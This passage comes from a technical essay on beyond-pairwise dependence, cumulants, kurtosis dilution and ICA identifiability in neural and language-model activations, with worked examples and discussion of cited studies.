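| 2, 2, 2 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

The total dependence is 0.87 bits. The pair distributions account for 0.36 bits, and the other 0.51 bits appear only among three or more neurons. So a linear mixture of independent sparse features can have more dependence beyond pairs than within them. This dependence isn't a sign of superposition, because the example has as many neurons as features and an invertible $W$.

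Cumulants do not detect this interaction. By the sum rule, only features that affect all three neurons contribute to a joint cumulant involving all three. There are no such features here, so every three-neuron cumulant is zero, at every order. The earlier AND example had a nonzero three-unit cumulant but no interaction beyond pairs. Three-neuron cumulants are a good test of whether a single feature affects all three neurons, but they do not measure how much the pair distributions leave unexplained.

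### From graded values to on/off states

Most studies of dependence beyond pairs use on/off units because this keeps the number of possible patterns manageable. They therefore need a rule for when a unit counts as on, and the choice of rule matters a great deal.

In the noisy version of the two features rotated by 45°, where $x_1 = (s_1 - s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $x_2 = (s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt2$, the neurons share 0.68 bits, but this dependence disappears if we record only their signs. Both neurons are positive exactly when $s_1 > |s_2|$. The other three sign combinations are likewise determined by which feature is larger in magnitude and what sign it has. Both features have the same symmetric distribution, so all four combinations have probability 1/4, and the signs are independent.

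If we instead count a neuron as on when its magnitude exceeds 1, the correlation is 0.97, the same as when we recorded whether each noiseless neuron was zero. If we count it as on only when its value is above +1, which is closer to how a biological neuron fires, the correlation is 0.43 and the mutual information is 0.08 bits. The graded neurons are the same in all three cases, so only the recording rule changes how much of their dependence appears as ordinary correlation.

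With more units, thresholding can also produce what the theorem forbids for graded neurons. Let four neurons carry four features of the same noisy, sparse kind:

$$\begin{aligned} x_1 &= \tfrac12(s_1+s_2+s_3+s_4), & x_2 &= \tfrac12(s_1-s_2+s_3-s_4),\\ x_3 &= \tfrac12(s_1+s_2-s_3-s_4), & x_4 &= \tfrac12(s_1-s_2-s_3+s_4). \end{aligned}$$

This is a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The signs of any two neurons are independent, for the same reason as before. The signs of any three are independent too, because flipping the sign of every feature flips all the neurons without changing any probabilities. But when exactly one feature is active, which happens on 29% of inputs, the number of negative neurons is always even. Over all inputs it is even 64% of the time, compared with 50% for independent signs. The four signs therefore have 0.06 bits of total dependence, although no pair or triple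 of them is dependent. The graded values of the neurons are pairwise dependent, as the theorem implies, and taking signs removes that dependence.

For the three neurons in the table, the amount of dependence beyond pairs varies greatly with the threshold. The on/off states have 0.42 bits of dependence beyond pairs if a neuron counts as on when either of its features is active, and 0.003 bits if both must be active.

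### A hidden feature shared by three units

For on/off units $\sigma_i$, equal to 1 when unit $i$ is on and 0 when it is off, the pairwise maximum-entropy model has the form

$$P(\sigma) = \frac1Z \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i \sigma_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j\Big).$$

Physicists call this the Ising model. The number $h_i$ sets how readily unit $i$ turns on, $J_{ij}$ is the interaction between units $i$ and $j$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Exactly one choice of $h$ and $J$ matches the rates and co-occurrences, as long as no pattern has probability zero.

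With three units, adding one more term, $\theta\,\sigma_1\sigma_2\sigma_3$, is enough to describe any distribution that gives every pattern a positive probability. If the units are interchangeable, let $p_k$ be the probability that a particular set of $k$ units is on and the others are off. Taking logarithms of the four probabilities and eliminating $h$, $J$ and $Z$ gives

$$\theta = \ln \frac{p_3\, p_1^3}{p_0\, p_2^3}.$$

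A pairwise model requires $\theta = 0$. This is the same as the condition $p_3/p_0 = (p_2/p_1)^3$ in Barreiro, Gjorgjieva and colleagues (2010), in *When Do Microcircuits Produce Beyond-Pairwise Correlations?*

Suppose that a hidden feature is active with probability 0.1. Three units each turn on with probability 0.8 when it is active and 0.05 when it isn't, independently of one another given the feature. One way to get these numbers from linear mixing is to let each neuron carry the on/off feature with weight 2.49 plus its own Gaussian noise of variance one, and to count it as on above 1.645. The probabilities are

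$$\begin{aligned} p_3 &= 0.1 \times 0.8^3 + 0.9 \times 0.05^3 = 0.0513,\\ p_2 &= 0.1 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 = 0.0149,\\ p_1 &= 0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.9 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^2 = 0.0438,\\ p_0 &= 0.1 \times 0.2^3 + 0.9 \times 0.95^3 = 0.7724, \end{aligned}$$

which gives $\theta \approx 0.52$. So the units have a three-way interaction, although the only thing connecting them is one shared feature.

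A restricted Boltzmann machine makes it clear where this term comes from. It is a model with visible and hidden on/off units, in which interactions run only between a visible and a hidden unit. The example is exactly such a machine with one hidden unit $s$:

$$P(\sigma, s) \propto \exp\big(aK + bs + wsK\big),$$

where $K$ is the number of visible units that are on. All the interactions here are pairwise. If we could record the feature as a fourth unit, a pairwise model would fit perfectly. Since we can't, we have to add up the probabilities for $s = 0$ and $s = 1$:

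$$\ln P(\sigma) = \text{const} + aK + \ln\!\big(1 + e^{\,b + wK}\big).$$

In this example $a = -2.94$, $b = -6.87$ and $w = 4.33$. A pairwise model for interchangeable units allows $\ln P$ to be any quadratic function of $K$, but the last term is not quadratic. Its values at $K = 0, 1, 2, 3$ are 0.001, 0.076, 1.944 and 6.123. The third difference, $F(3) - 3F(2) + 3F(1) - F(0)$, is zero for any quadratic. For this term it is 0.52, the same as $\theta$. With more visible units, the same term generally produces interactions of every order.

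The sign of $\theta$ depends on how often the feature is active. The curve $\ln(1+e^z)$ bends most sharply at $z = 0$, where the feature is equally likely to be active or inactive given the visible units. $\theta$ is positive if it takes more than 1.5 active units to reach that point, and negative if it takes fewer. With the same response probabilities, a feature that is active half the time gives $\theta = -2.10$. At an activation probability of about 0.14, $\theta$ is zero and a pairwise model fits the three units exactly, so a perfect pairwise fit does not rule out a hidden common cause.

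$\theta$ can also be sizeable when a pairwise model captures nearly all the dependence. In the example with probability 0.1, the three units have 0.26 bits of total dependence, of which only 0.0007 bits are beyond pairs, so it would take thousands of samples to distinguish the pairwise model from the true distribution. For the feature that is active half the time, the dependence beyond pairs is 0.025 bits.

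*Input nonlinearities can shape beyond-pairwise correlations and improve information transmission* (Zylberberg and Shea-Brown, 2012) shows that three-way terms can also arise when a unit combines its inputs nonlinearly. In its model, if units $j$ and $k$ are both on, unit $i$ receives $J_{ij} + J_{ik} + \gamma_{ijk}$, where $\gamma_{ijk}$ would be zero if the unit simply added its inputs. So finding a three-way term in data doesn't tell us whether it came from a hidden feature or from an interaction among the recorded units.

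### Pairwise models of the retina

The best-known evidence for pairwise models comes from biological neurons, called cells here to distinguish them from the coordinates of an activation vector. In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, Schneidman, Berry and colleagues recorded 40 ganglion cells, which are the retina's output cells, from a salamander retina responding to natural movies. They split the recording into 20-millisecond windows and marked a cell as on if it fired at least once in the window. Most pairwise correlations were weak, with 90% between −0.02 and 0.1.

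Even so, predictions that treated the cells as independent were badly wrong. Ten of the 40 cells fired in the same window several times a minute, whereas independent cells would do so about once every three weeks. Weak correlations between many pairs can add up to a large effect on the group, so such a failure is not evidence of interactions beyond pairs.

The pairwise model, fitted to 250 groups of ten cells, captured about 90% of the total dependence. It uses 55 parameters to describe each group's 1,024 possible firing patterns. In separate recordings from cultured cortical cells, it captured over 95%. The result also held for other movies, other window lengths and guinea pig retinas. An alternative model, in which each cell's firing rate follows the movie and the cells are otherwise independent, did worse in 232 of the 250 groups, despite having around 10,000 parameters.

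In one of their examples, two cells had almost no direct interaction ($J = -0.02$), but both interacted strongly with a third recorded cell (0.52 and 0.70), which gave the two a correlation of 0.11. This fits the pairwise model without any three-way term. If the third cell had not been recorded, it would have been a hidden common cause, like the feature above.

In *Spin glass models for a network of real neurons*, Tkačik, Schneidman and colleagues (2009) extended the fit to all 40 cells and concluded that pairwise interactions account for the higher-order correlations they observed. Nobody can compare the full distributions directly at this size, because 40 cells have about a trillion possible patterns and the recording contained roughly 190,000 windows, many of them not independent.

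Pairwise models fit less accurately when cells are strongly correlated, as neighbouring cortical cells are, according to the review *Modeling the correlated activity of neural populations* (Gardella, Marre and Mora, 2018). The review also cites a study of 24 cells in the somatosensory cortex, where describing how many cells were active at once required both pair and triplet interactions. Zylberberg and Shea-Brown mention recordings in which a decoder that used higher-order correlations identified the stimulus three times faster than one limited to pairs.

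### Which common inputs defeat pairwise models?

Barreiro and colleagues tried to explain why cells in the retina show so little dependence beyond pairs. They simulated three cells that each add a common input to a private one and fire if the total passes a threshold, and they searched the whole range of input strengths and thresholds. The amount of dependence beyond pairs was affected most by whether the input's distribution had one peak or two. The table gives the largest amount they found for each kind of input. For comparison, the maximum for three interchangeable on/off cells is 1 bit, which exclusive-or reaches.

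| Input | Largest dependence beyond pairs (bits) |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.004 |
| Skewed, one peak | 0.015 |
| Uniform | 0.019 |
| Two values, shared by all three cells | 0.091 |
| Two values, each input shared by two cells | over 0.5 |

A simple case shows why it matters whether the common input has one peak or two. Suppose the input is either on or off, and no cell can fire without it. If one or two cells fire, the input must have been on, so $p_2/p_1$ does not depend on how often it is on, but $p_3/p_0$ does. Changing how often the input is on changes one side of the pairwise condition and leaves the other fixed, so the two sides can't stay equal. With a single-peaked input, both ratios change together. For weak common input of variance $c$, the dependence beyond pairs grows as $c^2$ if the input has two peaks, but only as $c^3$ if it has one, or $c^4$ if that peak is symmetric.

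The last row of the table is the three-neuron mixture from earlier, where each on/off feature is shared by two neurons and a neuron turns on only if both of its features are active. The dependence beyond pairs is 0.003 bits if the features are active 10% of the time and 0.51 bits if they are active 80% of the time. Swapping on and off turns this rule into the one where either feature is enough, and turns rarely active features into frequently active ones, which is why sparse features gave 0.42 bits under that rule. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't determine whether pairwise interactions are enough to describe the neurons.

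Barreiro and colleagues modeled three retinal ganglion cells using recordings of the currents such cells receive in primates. Under constant light, the dependence beyond pairs was about 0.00003 bits. Even a rapid flicker between two light levels reached the cells as a single-peaked input, because the retina averages over time before the cells fire. On this account, pairwise models succeed because of the inputs these cells receive, so there is no general reason to expect the same in an artificial network, where a sparse feature with a large weight is a two-peaked input. Rare activity, as in SAE latents, can also make a pairwise model look better than it is.

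Gaussian inputs can also produce higher-order interactions when neurons are thresholded, particularly in large populations. Macke, Opper and Bethge (2010), in *An analytically tractable model of neural population activity*, studied the dichotomised Gaussian, in which correlated Gaussian inputs drive units that are on when their input is positive. Thresholding neurons that carry a mixture of Gaussian features would give the same model. Covariances describe all the dependence among the inputs, but the on/off units can have interactions of every order. Dependence beyond pairs among on/off units is therefore not evidence that the underlying features are sparse, or even non-Gaussian.

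For five units that are each on 10% of the time, the dependence beyond pairs is tiny but grows quickly with the pairwise correlation. Raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.1 increases it about tenfold, from 0.00007 to 0.0007 bits. At a correlation of 0.1, the pairwise model captures 98.7% of the total dependence among five units, but only 57% in the limit of infinitely many units with the same rate and correlation.

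In a very large dichotomised Gaussian population, the fraction of active units varies smoothly from one input to the next. A pairwise model of interchangeable units can't reproduce this. Its distribution of the number of active units has two sharp peaks, as if the population switched between two states with independent units in each. Macke and colleagues show that a model with interactions up to any fixed order $q$ has the same problem, because in the limit of a large population it behaves like a mixture of at most $q$ independent populations. Their calculation assumes that all units have the same rate and the same correlations, which real populations don't. Even so, a good fit to groups of ten neurons tells us little about whether pairwise interactions are enough to describe a whole layer.

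## How strong is the effect when many features are active at once?

A neuron in a large model may represent thousands of features, several of them active on the same input. Its value is then a sum of many small independent contributions, which is close to Gaussian. Jointly Gaussian neurons with zero covariance are independent, so the dependence between a pair of neurons weakens as more of their features are active at once, roughly in proportion to one over the mean number of active features. The neurons in a layer can still be strongly dependent as a group even when each pair is only weakly dependent.

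### The dilution law

Suppose that $m$ independent features reach a neuron. Each is a signed feature with unit variance and active values of fixed size, so its fourth cumulant is $1/p - 3$. If the neuron also has unit variance and weights the features equally, each weight is $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$. The cumulant sum rule then gives the neuron's excess kurtosis:

$$\kappa_4(x_i) = \sum_a W_{ia}^4\,\kappa_4(s_a) = m \cdot \frac{1}{m^2}\left(\frac1p - 3\right) = \frac{1/p-3}{m} \approx \frac{1}{pm}.$$

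The product $pm$ is the mean number of active features that reach the neuron.

Now add a second neuron that carries the same features with equal weights and is uncorrelated with the first. The products $W_{ia}^2W_{ja}^2$ are again all $1/m^2$, so

$$E[x_i^2x_j^2] = 1 + \frac{1/p-3}{m}.$$

Independent neurons would give exactly 1. The table applies the law to features that are active on one input in a thousand.

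| $p = 0.001$ | $m = 500$ | $m = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean number of active features | 0.5 | 10 |
| Excess kurtosis, and excess of $E[x_i^2x_j^2]$ over 1 | 2.0 | 0.10 |
| Correlation between $x_i^2$ and $x_j^2$ | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Inputs needed to detect the pair's dependence | 350 | 6,000 |
| Inputs needed to detect one neuron's kurtosis | 630 | 28,000 |

The last two rows give the number of independent inputs at which the expected effect equals three standard errors. For the pair, the averaged quantity is $(x_i^2-1)(x_j^2-1)$. Its standard deviation would be 2 for independent Gaussian neurons, but it is 2.5 when $m = 10{,}000$ and 12.5 when $m = 500$, because heavy tails make the estimate noisier as well as larger. Dividing three standard deviations by the effect and squaring the result gives the number of inputs.

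These samples are small for language models, which can easily process millions of tokens. In practice more samples are needed, partly because neighbouring tokens come from the same text and so are not independent inputs. A layer of 768 neurons also has about 295,000 pairs, and a threshold of three standard errors would flag several hundred of them by chance.

With unequal weights, $m$ in the formula for kurtosis becomes an effective number of features, $(\sum_a W_{ia}^2)^2 / \sum_a W_{ia}^4$, which can be far below the actual number. For example, a single feature with $p = 0.001$ that supplies a tenth of a neuron's variance adds about 10 to its excess kurtosis, a hundred times the total from 10,000 equally weighted features. A neuron is close to Gaussian only if no sparse feature supplies a large share of its variance.

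Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers*, prove a version of this law for transformer layers. They want to store activations with fewer bits, which works badly when a few values are extreme. They show that a dense orthogonal matrix that mixes $d$ independent coordinates shrinks their excess kurtosis by a factor of about $d$. A residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, prevents this because each coordinate also passes through unmixed. If the unmixed part supplies half of the variance, a quarter of the coordinate's excess kurtosis remains however many other coordinates the block mixes in. The proofs assume independent coordinates, which Ji and colleagues present as an approximation.

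The dilution law doesn't depend on whether there are more features than neurons. A rotation that spreads 768 features evenly over 768 neurons dilutes them in the same way. Adding features in superposition, with the same $p$, further weakens the dependence between each pair of neurons. A nearly Gaussian neuron could therefore carry no sparse features or a very large number of them.

### Why odd orders cancel

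The signed features above have no third cumulant, but on/off features do. At $p = 0.001$, an on/off feature scaled to unit variance has a third cumulant of about 32. The sum rule gives the neuron

$$\kappa_3(x_i) = \frac{32}{m^{3/2}}\sum_a \sigma_{ia},$$

where $\sigma_{ia}$ is the sign of the weight. If all 10,000 signs are positive, the result is 0.32, which is larger than the excess kurtosis. If the signs are random, their sum is typically around 100 rather than 10,000, and the third cumulant falls to about 0.003.

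The same cancellation happens in any joint cumulant where some neuron appears an odd number of times, because that neuron's signs remain in the sum. Every odd-order cumulant has such a neuron, since even counts can't add up to an odd total. Only cumulants such as $\kappa_{iijj}$, where every weight is squared, are unaffected. The cancellation is only statistical and requires many features with mixed signs.

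### Weak pairs in a strongly dependent layer

Take a layer of $n = 1{,}000$ uncorrelated neurons, each with equal weights on the same 10,000 features. Write $e$ for the excess of 0.1 from the table. Each squared neuron has variance $2 + e$, and each pair of squared neurons has covariance $e$. The squared length of the activation vector is the sum of all the squared neurons, so its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_i x_i^2\Big) = n(2+e) + n(n-1)e = 2n + n^2e.$$

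If the neurons were independent and Gaussian, the variance of the sum of squares would be 2,000. Here it is about 102,000, or 51 times as much, although the squares of any two neurons' activations have a correlation of only 0.05. The variance is so large because it includes nearly a million covariances (counting each pair twice), all of them positive. A few dozen inputs would be enough to notice the difference.

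The neurons have something in common, which is the number of active features, $K$. When 15 features are active, almost every neuron has a wider spread than when 5 are active. A single neuron's value gives little information about $K$, but a thousand values together nearly determine it. With random signs, the excess of a typical pair is

$$e \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(K)}{E[K]^2}.$$

For independent rare features, the variance of $K$ is about equal to its mean, which again gives $1/(pm)$. If features tend to be active together, $K$ varies more and the excess is larger. This increase can be measured by comparing real features with independent surrogates.

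Larger groups of neurons contain still more of the dependence. With random signs, the joint cumulant of four different neurons is typically only 0.001 in size, and detecting one such cumulant would take about nine million inputs. But the layer has 41 billion groups of four. In the sum of squared fourth-order cumulants over all index orders, groups of four different neurons contribute about 33 times as much as pairs. Testing groups one at a time is therefore not a practical way to find most of this structure.

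### Kurtosis of individual neurons

Few published measurements of kurtosis exist for individual neurons in language models. The closest match to the dilution law comes from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They measured the pre-activations of neurons in the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer block that applies a nonlinearity to each neuron separately. A pre-activation is the weighted sum a neuron computes before the nonlinearity. The measurements were taken across 100 million tokens in two GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M.

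Most neurons had a skew (the standardised third cumulant) of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3 (an excess of 0). The exceptions were "universal" neurons, which respond to the same inputs in models trained from different random starting points. In one GPT-2 Medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal. They had very high skew and kurtosis, as we would expect if one rare feature dominates each neuron.

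This pattern fits heavy dilution in most neurons, but a kurtosis of "about 3" could mean an excess of 0.1 or 0, which have very different implications under the dilution law. The data could distinguish the two, because with 100 million independent tokens the standard error for a Gaussian neuron would be about 0.0005.

It matters that kurtosis is measured before the nonlinearity. If a neuron's input is exactly Gaussian with mean zero, its output after a ReLU has an excess kurtosis of 2.4, so a high value after the nonlinearity is not evidence of sparse features.

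*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports the average kurtosis of residual stream coordinates on five text-classification datasets. The averages run from 3.16 to 3.99 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 3.02 to 3.94 in a fine-tuned GPT-2. Under the dilution law, Llama's excess kurtosis of 0.16 to 0.99 would correspond to one to six active features per coordinate.

That conversion is unreliable, though. Haider and colleagues measured each coordinate within one class of text at a time, such as sports news, and only at the last token, where the model predicts the class. Fixing the class and the position removes much of the variation that features would cause over ordinary text. An average over coordinates can also hide a few extreme ones. Nearly all the neurons pass an additional test for being Gaussian, but the test only requires each cumulative distribution to stay within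 0.1 of the Gaussian one, so rare large values have little effect on the result.

Ji and colleagues found much heavier tails in the residual stream. They trained 24-layer transformers with and without residual connections. With residual connections and AdamW, a variant of Adam, excess kurtosis kept growing throughout training. KL Shampoo, an optimiser that rescales whole weight matrices, slowed the growth but left heavy tails. Without residual connections, and with orthogonal starting weights, excess kurtosis stayed near zero, ending at 0.26 in layer 16, which agrees with their proofs. Their histograms describe a layer's activations as a whole, however, and excess kurtosis measured this way can be high simply because some coordinates have a larger scale than others, even if each coordinate is Gaussian.

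Some studies of outliers, such as *From Attention to Activation* (2024), compute kurtosis across the coordinates of one token's vector rather than across tokens for one coordinate. If a single coordinate is always far larger than the rest, this kurtosis approaches the number of coordinates, even if the large coordinate is constant and therefore independent of everything else. These values can't be compared with the dilution law.

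### A shared scale can look like superposition

Even a clear correlation between squared neurons need not come from sparse features. Suppose that the activation vector is

$$x = r\,g,$$

where $g$ is a vector of independent Gaussians with unit variance and $r$ is a positive number, independent of $g$, that changes from token to token. Scale it so that $E[r^2] = 1$. The neurons are then uncorrelated, but for any two of them

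$$E[x_i^2x_j^2] = E[r^4] = 1 + \mathrm{Var}(r^2),$$

and each neuron's excess kurtosis is $3\,\mathrm{Var}(r^2)$. A variance of 0.1 in $r^2$ reproduces the excess for a pair that mixes 10,000 sparse features, with no sparse features and no superposition.

A few very large activations have the same effect. If one token in a thousand has a vector ten times as long as the others, the excess for every pair is about 8, and each neuron's excess kurtosis is about 24. Removing those tokens would remove all the dependence.

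*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), a review, describes coordinates with unusually large values in transformers' residual streams, which get larger in bigger models. It also describes vision transformers in which some background patches of an image have unusually long vectors. It reports that residual vectors grow exponentially from layer to layer, but this matters less here, because growth common to all tokens in a layer doesn't change the relative lengths of their vectors.

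The ratio of a neuron's excess kurtosis to the excess for a pair can distinguish the two explanations only if the weights on the features are equal. The ratio is three in the scale model and one in the dilution law for equal weights. Along a random direction, however, the weights are approximately Gaussian, which triples the neuron's excess kurtosis and leaves the pair's excess unchanged, so the ratio is three under both explanations. They agree because the number of active features acts as a scale that the whole layer shares.

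### What row normalisation can separate

Row normalisation divides each token's activation vector by its length. In the scale model, this cancels the shared scale $r$ completely. Transformers already normalise the residual vector before each MLP, so most of this shared scale is missing from the near-Gaussian MLP pre-activations that Gurnee and colleagues found.

Row normalisation also largely determines the result for random directions. Take any vector $x$ of length $\sqrt n$ and average over all unit directions $u$:

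$$\text{average of } (u\cdot x)^4 = \frac{3n}{n+2}.$$

When a vector is projected onto random directions, the average fourth power of the projection depends only on the vector's length, which normalisation makes the same for every activation vector. If the normalised activations also have mean zero and equal variance in all directions, their average excess kurtosis over random directions is therefore $-6/(n+2)$, or about −0.008 for 768 neurons, whether or not the network has sparse features. Real activations don't meet these conditions exactly, so the average may differ somewhat from this value.

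Activations are much further from Gaussian along feature directions than along random ones. Suppose that 1,000 neurons carry 10,000 features with $p = 0.001$ in a tight frame. Along one feature's direction, that feature supplies a tenth of the variance, and the other features supply the rest through their overlaps. The excess kurtosis is about 10, compared with about 0.3 along a random direction. Row normalisation reduces the excess kurtosis to about zero along the random direction but leaves it at about 11 along the feature direction. In the scale model, normalisation would reduce it to about zero along every direction. So if some directions remain far from Gaussian after normalisation, a single shared scale can't be the whole explanation.

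Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, made this kind of comparison in June 2026, although their aim was to find interpretable directions. They used GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each model they sampled one million token positions from a varied collection of texts and recorded the residual stream after every block. They then normalised each vector and measured the excess kurtosis of its projections onto three sets of directions:

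- 32,768 random unit directions per layer.
- The decoder directions of publicly available SAEs, which are the directions that SAE latents add to the reconstruction.
- The directions found by ICA, which searches for projections that are as non-Gaussian as possible.

In all three models, random directions were close to Gaussian, SAE directions had higher excess kurtosis, and ICA directions had the highest. Liu and Han plot the median and the middle half of each set by layer, so a few extreme directions can't account for the difference.

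In a random sample of 50 ICA components from GPT-2 Small, excess kurtosis ranges from −1.1 to 298, and half the values are above 23. The component with the highest value responds to the word "after", and one that responds to the language of video games has a value of 31. In all three models, components with higher kurtosis tended to need less preceding text to become active, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. At least some of the extreme values therefore come from recognisable, rare properties of the text.

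The SAE result is the most useful one for the question of mixing. The SAE directions stand out after normalisation, as the directions of sparse features should, even though the SAEs weren't trained to maximise kurtosis. However, their training does reward sparse activity, which is closely related to high kurtosis. The result also doesn't show that there are more features than neurons, because a rotation of 768 sparse features in 768 neurons would produce the same contrast.

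The other two sets of directions are less informative. ICA directions are bound to score highly because ICA selects for non-Gaussianity. The random directions are near-Gaussian largely because of the normalisation. They are also not neurons, and the network's own coordinates can be special, as the universal neurons show. Liu and Han did not measure individual neurons.

*Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023) examines how many samples are needed to detect one unknown non-Gaussian direction among $d$ dimensions when the covariance is the identity. In principle, a number proportional to $d$ is enough, but a wide class of practical algorithms needs a number that grows as $d^2$, assuming a widely used but unproven conjecture. For GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions, $d^2$ is about 590,000. For Gemma 2 2B, with 2,304 dimensions, it is 5.3 million,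 more than the million positions available. Because $d^2$ is a growth rate, these figures are not exact thresholds, and a strongly non-Gaussian direction is easier to find.

In pure Gaussian noise with Gemma's dimensions and a million samples, pointing a direction at one sample gives an excess kurtosis of about 5. Liu and Han's version of ICA maximises a measure of non-Gaussianity that depends much less on single points than kurtosis does. SAE directions avoid most of this problem because the SAEs were fixed before the comparison.

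Row normalisation also has limits. If one coordinate is very large on some tokens, dividing by the length shrinks all the other coordinates there, which gives them a new shared scale. Normalisation also can't remove separate scales that affect different groups of directions, such as one group that varies more in computer code and another that varies more in fiction. Measuring the neurons' dependence before and after normalisation, with and without the longest vectors, would show how much of it is due to differences in length and how much to the longest vectors.

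### Cumulants of the model's predictions

Viswanathan and Park (2025), in *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion*, also used cumulants to study GPT-2 and Pythia, but they applied them to predictions rather than neurons. At each layer they used a trained probe to turn the activations into logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. For a prompt with $N$ tokens, let $p_i$ be the prediction at position $i$ and $\bar p$ the average prediction. Writing $S$ for entropy and $D$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another,

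$$\frac1N\sum_i S(p_i) = S(\bar p) - \frac1N\sum_i D(p_i\,\|\,\bar p), \qquad D(p_i\,\|\,\bar p) = \sum_{k\ge2}\frac{\kappa_k}{k!}.$$

The $\kappa_k$ are cumulants of the difference between a possible next token's logit in the average prediction and its logit at position $i$, where the token is drawn from $p_i$.

For ordinary text in GPT-2 Large, the higher cumulants rose through the middle layers, levelled off and then fell slightly near the final layer. When Viswanathan and Park shuffled the prompt's tokens, the higher cumulants stayed near zero. The second cumulant stayed close to 1 for both ordinary and shuffled text. In Pythia-160M, all the cumulants grew during training before levelling off. Mathematical prompts gave lower second and third cumulants than web text but higher sixth and seventh cumulants in the middle layers.

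Viswanathan and Park conclude that models progressively learn higher-order correlations in their data. Their results show that the shape of the predictions depends on meaningful word order and develops with training. But each cumulant describes how one number varies over the vocabulary, and the calculation uses no joint statistic of two neurons. A model whose neurons were all independent could still produce sharply non-Gaussian logit differences, so these results neither support nor contradict the dilution law.

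## When do the neurons' statistics determine the features?

If a network mixes independent features linearly, the neurons' covariance never determines the feature directions, but the higher-order dependence among neurons usually does. This holds even in superposition, although the neurons' activations then don't determine every feature's value on every input. Finding the directions can take far more data than any experiment provides.

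### What covariance leaves open

No method can recover the scale, sign or order of $W$'s columns from the activations alone. Doubling a column and halving that feature's values gives the same activations, and so does flipping the sign of both or listing the features in a different order. Statisticians call $W$ identifiable if the distribution of $x$ determines it up to these three choices. Since the scale is arbitrary, we can give every feature unit variance.

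If the features are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix is then $WW^{\top}$. Let $U$ be any orthogonal matrix with one row and column per feature. Replacing $W$ with $WU$ gives

$$(WU)(WU)^{\top} = W\,UU^{\top}\,W^{\top} = WW^{\top},$$

so the covariance is the same for every choice of $U$. With 768 neurons and 768 features, $W$ has 589,824 entries and the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct ones. The 294,528 numbers that are missing are the angles of a rotation. If all the features are Gaussian, nothing else in the data can supply them.

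Non-Gaussian features do supply them, because mixing independent features makes them look more Gaussian. Suppose that $W$ is square and orthogonal, and that we project the neurons onto a direction $u$ of length one. Write $c_a = (u \cdot w_a)^2$ for the share of the projection's variance that comes from feature $a$. The shares add up to one, and the cumulant sum rule gives

$$\kappa_4(u\cdot x) = \sum_a c_a^2\,\kappa_4(s_a) \;\le\; \sum_a c_a\,\kappa_4(s_a),$$

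if all the features have positive fourth cumulants. The two sides are equal only when one share is 1 and the rest are 0, which means that $u$ points along a single feature. Each feature direction is a peak of the excess kurtosis. For the two features rotated by 45°, the excess kurtosis is 7 along either feature and falls to 3.5 halfway between them, which is where the neurons' axes lie.

Comon's 1994 theorem applies to any distributions, including those with zero fourth cumulant. If $W$ is square and invertible and the features are independent, $W$ is identifiable exactly when at most one feature is Gaussian. A single Gaussian feature can still be identified because, after whitening, its direction is the only one perpendicular to all the others. If two features are Gaussian, every pair of perpendicular directions in the plane they span fits equally well.

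### ICA step by step

Independent component analysis turns this into a procedure. In one example, $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $x_2 = s_2$, where both features are signed, have unit variance and are active with probability 0.1. The neurons have a correlation of 0.71.

1. **Centre.** Subtract each neuron's mean, which is already zero here.
2. **Whiten.** Multiply the neuron vector by the inverse square root of its covariance matrix. This gives $z_1 = (2s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt5$ and $z_2 = (-s_1 + 2s_2)/\sqrt5$, which are uncorrelated and have unit variance. The matrix that connects them to the features is now a rotation by about 27°. Each output has an excess kurtosis of 4.76.
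3. **Rotate.** Turn the axes until the outputs are as non-Gaussian as possible. At the right angle both reach an excess kurtosis of 7, and they are the two features, up to sign and order.
4. **Undo the whitening.** Multiply the directions found in the rotated space by the square root of the covariance matrix. This gives (1, 0) and (1, 1), the columns of $W$.

Whitening cuts the number of free parameters by about half, because the search then covers only orthogonal matrices instead of all invertible ones. Cardoso's identity explains why the third step can find independent outputs by looking for non-Gaussian ones. After whitening, a rotation changes only the outputs' separate negentropies, so the mutual information is lowest when the sum of these is highest. As Hyvärinen points out, the algorithm therefore needs only the distribution of each output, not the joint distribution. Most versions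 score each output's distribution with a smooth function that is less sensitive to extreme values than kurtosis is.

The search in step 3 usually starts from a random rotation and improves it in small steps, so it can get stuck at a local optimum. It also returns "components" when the input is pure noise. Hyvärinen recommends running it on separate datasets and keeping the components that match across datasets more closely than they would if the rotation after whitening were random. He considers testing the outputs for independence less useful, because ICA often finds good components even when they are clearly dependent.

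ICA can need a lot of data. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) reports experiments with FastICA, a popular ICA algorithm, on data with a single non-Gaussian direction hidden among $d$ dimensions. FastICA failed to find this direction with $d^2$ samples, the scale at which the best efficient methods work, but found it within a few steps with $d^4$. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, $d^4$ is about 350 billion. This isn't a threshold, because $d^4$ only describes how the number of samples needed grows with $d$. Strongly non-Gaussian directions also seem to be much easier to find, since Liu and Han found some in GPT-2 Small with a million token positions.

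### Directions without values

Wang and Seigal distinguish recovering $W$ from recovering the feature values on a given input. The two problems coincide when $W$ is square. In superposition, $W$ has no inverse, so the feature values generally cannot be recovered, though it may still be possible to recover $W$.

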